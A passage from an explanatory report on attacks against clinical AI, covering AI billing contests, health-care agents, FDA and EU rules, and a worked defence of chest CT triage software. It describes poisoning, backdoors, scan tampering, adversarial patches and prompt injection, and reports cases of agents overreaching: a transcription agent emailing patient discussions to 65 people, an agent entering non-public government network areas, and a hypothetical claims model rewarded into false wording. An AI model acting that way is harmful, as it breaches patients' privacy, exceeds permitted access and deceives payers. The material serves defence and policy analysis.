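Slee's objection is convincing for billing codes but weaker for altered images. A doctor who changes the pixels in a photograph of a mole has falsified evidence, even if the mole needs to be removed. Slee fears that storing a hash of each image would take away doctors' discretion, but a hash would reveal only that someone had changed the file. The doctor could still explain the case or appeal. Even truthful coding can have side effects, because a diagnosis that a doctor omits to secure payment may also be missing when a risk model reads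 the patient's record.

### AI on both sides of an insurance claim

Insurers and healthcare providers now both have software that could speed up this contest. *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that both increasingly use AI for claims and for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The paper raises concerns about opaque decisions, poor performance on some tasks and staff who trust the software too readily. It concludes that neither insurers nor providers have fully ensured responsible use.

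This is evidence that both sides use AI, but not that either trains its software to deceive the other's. Deception could develop without anyone intending it. A hospital might train a program to write claims and reward it whenever the insurer paid, much as researchers trained programs to get past spam and malware filters. Suppose the most successful truthful wording wins approval for 75% of claims and a false one for 90%. If the reward depends only on payment, training will favour the false wording. To prevent this, the hospital would have to check the claims against patients' records.

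Billing totals alone could not prove that this had happened. If a hospital submitted costlier codes after adopting AI, the software might be exaggerating illness, or it might be finding real diagnoses that doctors used to leave out. An insurer that refused more claims after adopting AI might be catching more unjustified claims or refusing more justified ones. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by asking clinicians to review a random sample of records without knowing what the hospital had billed or the insurer had decided.

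### AI agents in health care

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with other software, so a planted instruction could lead to an action as well as a wrong answer. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company. In the survey, 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them, while 72% of the leaders surveyed said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval.

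Imprivata stands to gain commercially from concern about unapproved agents. If the 250 officials were a random sample, the margin of error on the 28% figure would be about six percentage points, but people who work on security and AI strategy may not come from typical hospitals. The survey also does not distinguish an agent that books appointments from one that can change a doctor's orders. The 72% figure covers AI tools in general, so it is not the share of organisations with unapproved agents.

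Bettelheim describes two incidents, neither of which was an attack on clinical AI. In 2024, with no attacker involved, a transcription agent from Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. In 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government network, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Experts also warned that an outsider could take over a doctor's agent through prompt injection, but Bettelheim gives no example of this happening in a hospital.

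Utah has meanwhile begun to test AI that starts treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in October 2026. Its software analyses a scan of the patient's face and chooses among eight topical medicines. Because patients supply the scan, they could in principle alter it to influence the prescription. They would gain little, and the medicines' most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

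### Comparison with ransomware and data theft

Ordinary computer crime leaves much clearer evidence than adversarial attacks do. Ransomware criminals have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims across the United States, disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies. Data theft is less obvious, but it is often discovered when the thieves threaten to publish the records or try to sell them.

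Someone who alters a scan or poisons a model usually has good reason to hide it, so counts of reported cases would make adversarial attacks look rarer, relative to ransomware, than they are.

Outside criminals also have good reasons to prefer ransomware. An intruder who gets into a hospital's network, as Mirsky and colleagues did with permission, may be able to lock or steal thousands of files with general-purpose tools, and the hospital then has a strong reason to pay. To make money from an altered scan, the intruder would have to choose a patient and find someone who would profit from the wrong diagnosis. An attacker can also use ransomware to disable clinical AI without knowing any machine learning, because a model cannot read scans from an archive that is out of service.

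Billing insiders have different incentives because they can profit directly from a changed decision. Passwords and encryption offer little protection against someone whose job is to submit claims.

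## What regulators require and what hospitals can do

Rules for medical devices do little about billing insiders. They mostly bind manufacturers, and they cover the program that reads a scan but often not the insurer's payment software. They also differ in force. Manufacturers must obey the law. Guidance describes how a regulator expects them to do so, but they can usually comply in another way. Advice from standards bodies and professional groups is binding only if a law or contract adopts it.

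### United States: a general law and an unfinished draft

The binding US rule, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, applies to "cyber devices", roughly those whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, show that its processes keep the device reasonably secure, and list the device's software components. The law covers software in general and does not mention data poisoning or evasion.

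The FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends how to design devices and what to document. The consultancy Innolitics explains in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) that the agency wants security to be part of a manufacturer's whole quality system, including purchasing. Purchasing matters for AI because many manufacturers build on pretrained models made by others.

The FDA's most specific advice on attacks against AI is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025) is labelled "Not for implementation" and contains only non-binding recommendations. The agency put it on the second-tier list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made finalising it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months.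 The FDA's separate guidance on planned changes to AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final.

The FDA's draft guidance names both poisoning and evasion. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, a law firm's summary, briefly defines both. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* also lists model theft, data leakage and several other threats. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025), the FDA wants manufacturers of cyber devices to address these risks when they apply to sell a product.

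Other parts of the draft would help against attacks, although the FDA wrote them mainly to address ordinary errors. The FDA asks which dataset a pretrained model was trained on and how the manufacturer obtained the model. The answers could reveal a doubtful source, but a source that looks clean can still contain poisoned examples. The FDA also asks about any difference between the tested and released versions, which would make an unexplained change to the parameters harder to overlook.

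The draft suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and it calls for separate results for different groups of patients. These results might expose the hypothetical lung-cancer model that Abtahi and colleagues described, which missed tumours mainly in certain groups, but they would not expose a backdoor, no matter how many hospitals supplied the scans.

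The FDA also wants a description detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. It would also help an attacker build a surrogate, so it matters that the manufacturer sends it to the FDA and does not have to publish it. Bortsova and colleagues advised keeping such details secret for this reason.

Hogan Lovells lists six security objectives for cyber devices: authenticity, integrity, authorisation, availability, confidentiality and secure updates. A device could meet all six and still fail under an evasion attack. For example, an ophthalmologist could fix an adversarial patch to a camera lens. The photograph would still be genuine, submitted by an authorised user and unaltered after capture.

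### European Union: Article 15 and a later deadline

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or specify how strong a test attack should be, so much depends on the supporting technical standards.

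AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The device laws are the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers laboratory tests. Industry groups wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through these two laws alone, but the final compromise kept the AI Act alongside them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

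The same compromise postponed the AI Act's requirements for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, sets the new date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says both dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 15.

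Software that ranks patients in an emergency department could fall under the earlier date, because the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Its manufacturer would need legal advice on which date applies. For other AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, the date is August 2028.

Even then, a system that was already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly. A hospital that installs an older scan reader in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without the manufacturer having to meet Article 15. The MDR would still apply. It requires manufacturers to take account of information security and to specify protection against unauthorised access, but it does not mention poisoning or adversarial examples.

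Under the AI Act, hospitals also have to follow the provider's instructions for a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. These duties are in Section 3, so the postponement covers them as well.

### Advice on describing attacks

Manufacturers and regulators need common terms for the attacks that a device should resist. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), provides such terms and is meant to inform later standards. According to a summary in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2026), the taxonomy covers types of machine learning, the stage at which an attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, along with ways to reduce the harm. A manufacturer could use it to check its threat model for gaps, although it is not a test that a product can pass.

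For health care, Hogan Lovells points to AAMI CR515:2025, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body. The report gives detailed, voluntary guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

Rules and advice do not show how many manufacturers test their models against attacks. The FDA keeps most of a manufacturer's submission confidential and usually publishes only a summary. Counting the manufacturers whose summaries mention robustness or security testing would measure disclosure more than practice, because a manufacturer might test thoroughly without mentioning it, or report "cybersecurity testing" that covered only passwords and encryption.

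### An example: triage of chest CT scans

Suppose a hospital sends 200 chest CT scans a day to a program that looks for emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lungs, and moves those scans up the radiologist's worklist. An attacker might want to delay one patient's diagnosis or disrupt the whole department. The example is invented, but the attack routes are those described in earlier sections.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does |
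|---|---|
| Before or during the scan | Places a pattern or object where the scanner will record it, or takes over the scanner's computer |
| Network or image archive | Edits the scan or swaps it for another patient's |
| Model supply | Poisons the training data or alters the parameters |
| Worklist | Changes the program's answer before the radiologist sees it |
| Availability | Locks, overloads or disconnects the program |

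#### Signed images

A hash reveals tampering only if the attacker cannot also replace the stored hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The scanner computes a hash of the image and signs it with a secret key, and the triage program checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who edits the scan can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the secret key. A signature made at the scanner's workstation would have exposed edits by the device that Mirsky and colleagues hid in a hospital, if the receiving software had checked it.

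The signature has to cover the patient's identity and the time of the scan as well as the pixels. Otherwise, an attacker could attach one patient's name to a validly signed scan of someone else.

Signing blocks attacks through the network and archive, but it cannot reveal a harmful input made before the scanner signs the image. If malicious software controls the scanner's computer, the altered scan will receive a valid signature and may look more trustworthy for having one. A poisoned model will also misread a genuine, signed scan. The worklist remains open to tampering unless the AI program signs its answers and the worklist software checks the signatures.

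Signatures can also break when staff correct a misspelled name or an archive compresses an image, because both change the file. If this happened to 1% of scans, the hospital would have two false alarms a day. An archive could sign its own changes, but an intruder who controlled the archive could then sign malicious changes too.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when a scan's signature fails verification. If the program rejects the scan and nobody follows it up, an attacker can delay a diagnosis by damaging a single byte of the file. Sending every rejected scan promptly to a radiologist would avoid this.

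#### Access control

Access control limits who can open the archive, change the worklist or update the model. It blocks many routes of attack for outsiders and for staff who do not need that access. For example, a technician might be able to add scans but not replace old ones, and two people might have to approve every model update.

The hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues showed that passwords alone are weak protection. A second check, such as a code from a physical key, would make a stolen password less useful. Hiding the program's scores and limiting how often anyone can resubmit a scan would slow an attacker, as with spam filters.

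Someone with a legitimate reason to handle scans can still misuse their access. The hospital's access rules also cannot stop a data supplier from poisoning the model before the manufacturer delivers it.

#### Limits on what the software may do

Limiting what a program can do on its own reduces the harm from a wrong answer, whatever caused it. Utah set a similar limit when it kept controlled drugs out of its refill pilot. The hospital could let the triage program move scans up the list but not remove them, write diagnoses or mark scans as read, so a radiologist would still read every scan.

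This rule has a gap, because moving some scans up pushes the rest down. Suppose a radiologist reads ten scans an hour and a patient with a blood clot is tenth in the queue. If an attacker hides the clot from the program, the radiologist will still reach the scan within an hour. But if the attacker also keeps making later scans look urgent, the patient could wait indefinitely.

The hospital could close this gap by reserving every other reading for the scan that has waited longest. The patient would then wait at most two hours, however many false emergencies the attacker created. The hospital would not need to know anything about the attack, but some urgent scans would wait behind routine ones even on days without an attack. The two-hour limit also depends on ordinary worklist software that the attacker has not altered.

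The limit does not prevent a wrong diagnosis. If someone has edited the scan convincingly, the radiologist may miss the disease too, as most did when Mirsky and colleagues removed cancers from scans.

#### Monitoring

Because a radiologist reads every scan, the hospital can compare the program's answers with the final reports. Suppose 5% of scans, or 300 in a 30-day month, show an emergency, and the program normally misses 10% of them. It would miss about 30 a month, with a standard deviation of about 5. An attack that caused 30 extra misses a month would stand out, but one that caused five would look like ordinary variation.

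Monitoring can therefore reveal a badly poisoned model or a flood of false emergencies, and limit how long the harm lasts. It does not prevent attacks, and it will probably miss one on a single patient. It also fails if an edited scan deceives both the program and the radiologist, because their answers will agree. A rise in errors could have an innocent cause, such as a new scanner.

The hospital could also run the same 50 stored scans through the program every night. A changed answer would show that someone had altered or replaced the model, or that the manufacturer had updated it. This check would miss a backdoor, and an attacker who knew which scans the hospital used could keep the answers to those scans the same.

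#### A fallback

A fallback lets the department keep working when the program is unavailable or staff no longer trust it. Radiologists could return to reading scans in order of arrival, with the referring doctor marking urgent cases. Having this fallback greatly reduces what an attacker can gain by disabling the program and makes it easier to switch the program off when monitoring suggests a problem.

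The fallback does not help if ransomware locks the image archive, because nobody can then open the scans. The hospital needs a separate way to view images at the scanner in that case. The fallback also cannot undo delays that happened before anyone noticed the attack.

Switching the program off can also harm patients. If it normally gets ten emergency cases a day read 45 minutes sooner, those patients would wait longer without it, and an attacker might raise false alarms to cause that delay. Staff therefore need to know in advance who can switch the program off, what evidence justifies doing so and how to check that it is safe to restart. A practice run would show whether the department has enough radiologists to manage without it.

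These five measures do little to stop someone from poisoning the model before it reaches the hospital. The hospital can compare the hash of the model it receives with the manufacturer's official one. It can also ask the manufacturer where the training data and pretrained parts came from, what kind of attacker the manufacturer assumed in its threat model, and who tried to defeat the defences. But a single hospital may have little power to demand answers, which is one reason to consider requiring them by law.

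### Whether to make adversarial testing compulsory

The main argument for legally requiring independent testing is that neither a clinical study nor a manufacturer's own assurance shows how well a model would withstand an adaptive attack. Hospitals usually lack the expertise and access to test this themselves, but one good test by an independent team could inform all of a manufacturer's customers.

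Industry groups object to additional AI rules in general. Two major trade associations consider the FDA draft at least partly redundant, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* argues that adding AI Act duties to the MDR increases paperwork and could slow patients' access without raising standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

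These groups have a commercial interest in lighter rules, and their objections are not specifically about adversarial testing. Their complaint about redundancy is weak here, because a clinical study does not include an attacker who chooses the inputs. Their concerns about cost and delay are more serious. A $100,000 test would add $500 per hospital for a product used in 200 hospitals, but $20,000 per hospital for one used in five. A uniform requirement could therefore drive out small manufacturers or tools for rare diseases.

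Delay can also harm patients. Suppose a triage program would prevent four deaths a year, and testing postponed its release by three months. One more patient would die because of the delay, so the testing would have to prevent at least one death over the product's lifetime to make up for it. Nobody knows how often attackers will target such programs, so the benefit of testing is hard to estimate. The manufacturer could shorten the delay by running the attack tests alongside its clinical study instead of afterwards.

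A compulsory test could also create false confidence. If none of 300 altered scans fooled a model, the tester could be 95% confident that the same attack would succeed less than 1% of the time on similar scans, but a different attack might still succeed every time. If the regulator published a fixed list of attacks, attackers could read it, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to train their models against that list.

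An adaptive test avoids part of this problem because the testers study the particular defence. But it needs scarce specialists, and two teams may reach different results, which would make it harder for a regulator to treat manufacturers consistently. The test also cannot prove that no successful attack exists. A useful rule would specify the attacker's access, the harm to look for and the minimum effort required of the testers, but let them choose their methods. Their report to the regulator would then describe what they tried and what succeeded, rather than just record a pass.

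Generative AI makes complete testing even less realistic. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. The agency's discussion paper acknowledges that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency is considering competency-based evaluation. A model could show competence on a sample of medical tasks and still obey a planted instruction, so the evaluation would also need to include hostile inputs.

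Manufacturers also update models after approval. A predetermined change control plan lets them make certain updates that the FDA has reviewed in advance, without a new submission for each one. This could help them respond quickly to a new attack, but retraining might weaken an earlier defence or introduce poisoned data. The plan could require them to repeat the attack tests before releasing each retrained version.

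Compulsory testing is most justified where software acts before a person checks its answer, or where nobody looks at the image at all. In its discussion paper, the FDA proposes to judge generative devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in principle. Regulators could use the same two criteria to decide how much adversarial testing a device needs. Software that sent patients home without a radiologist reading their images would then need independent adaptive testing before release. A smaller test could be enough for a triage program that can only reorder a worklist, with a guaranteed maximum wait. That test would focus on attacks that flood the list with false emergencies or get around the wait limit.
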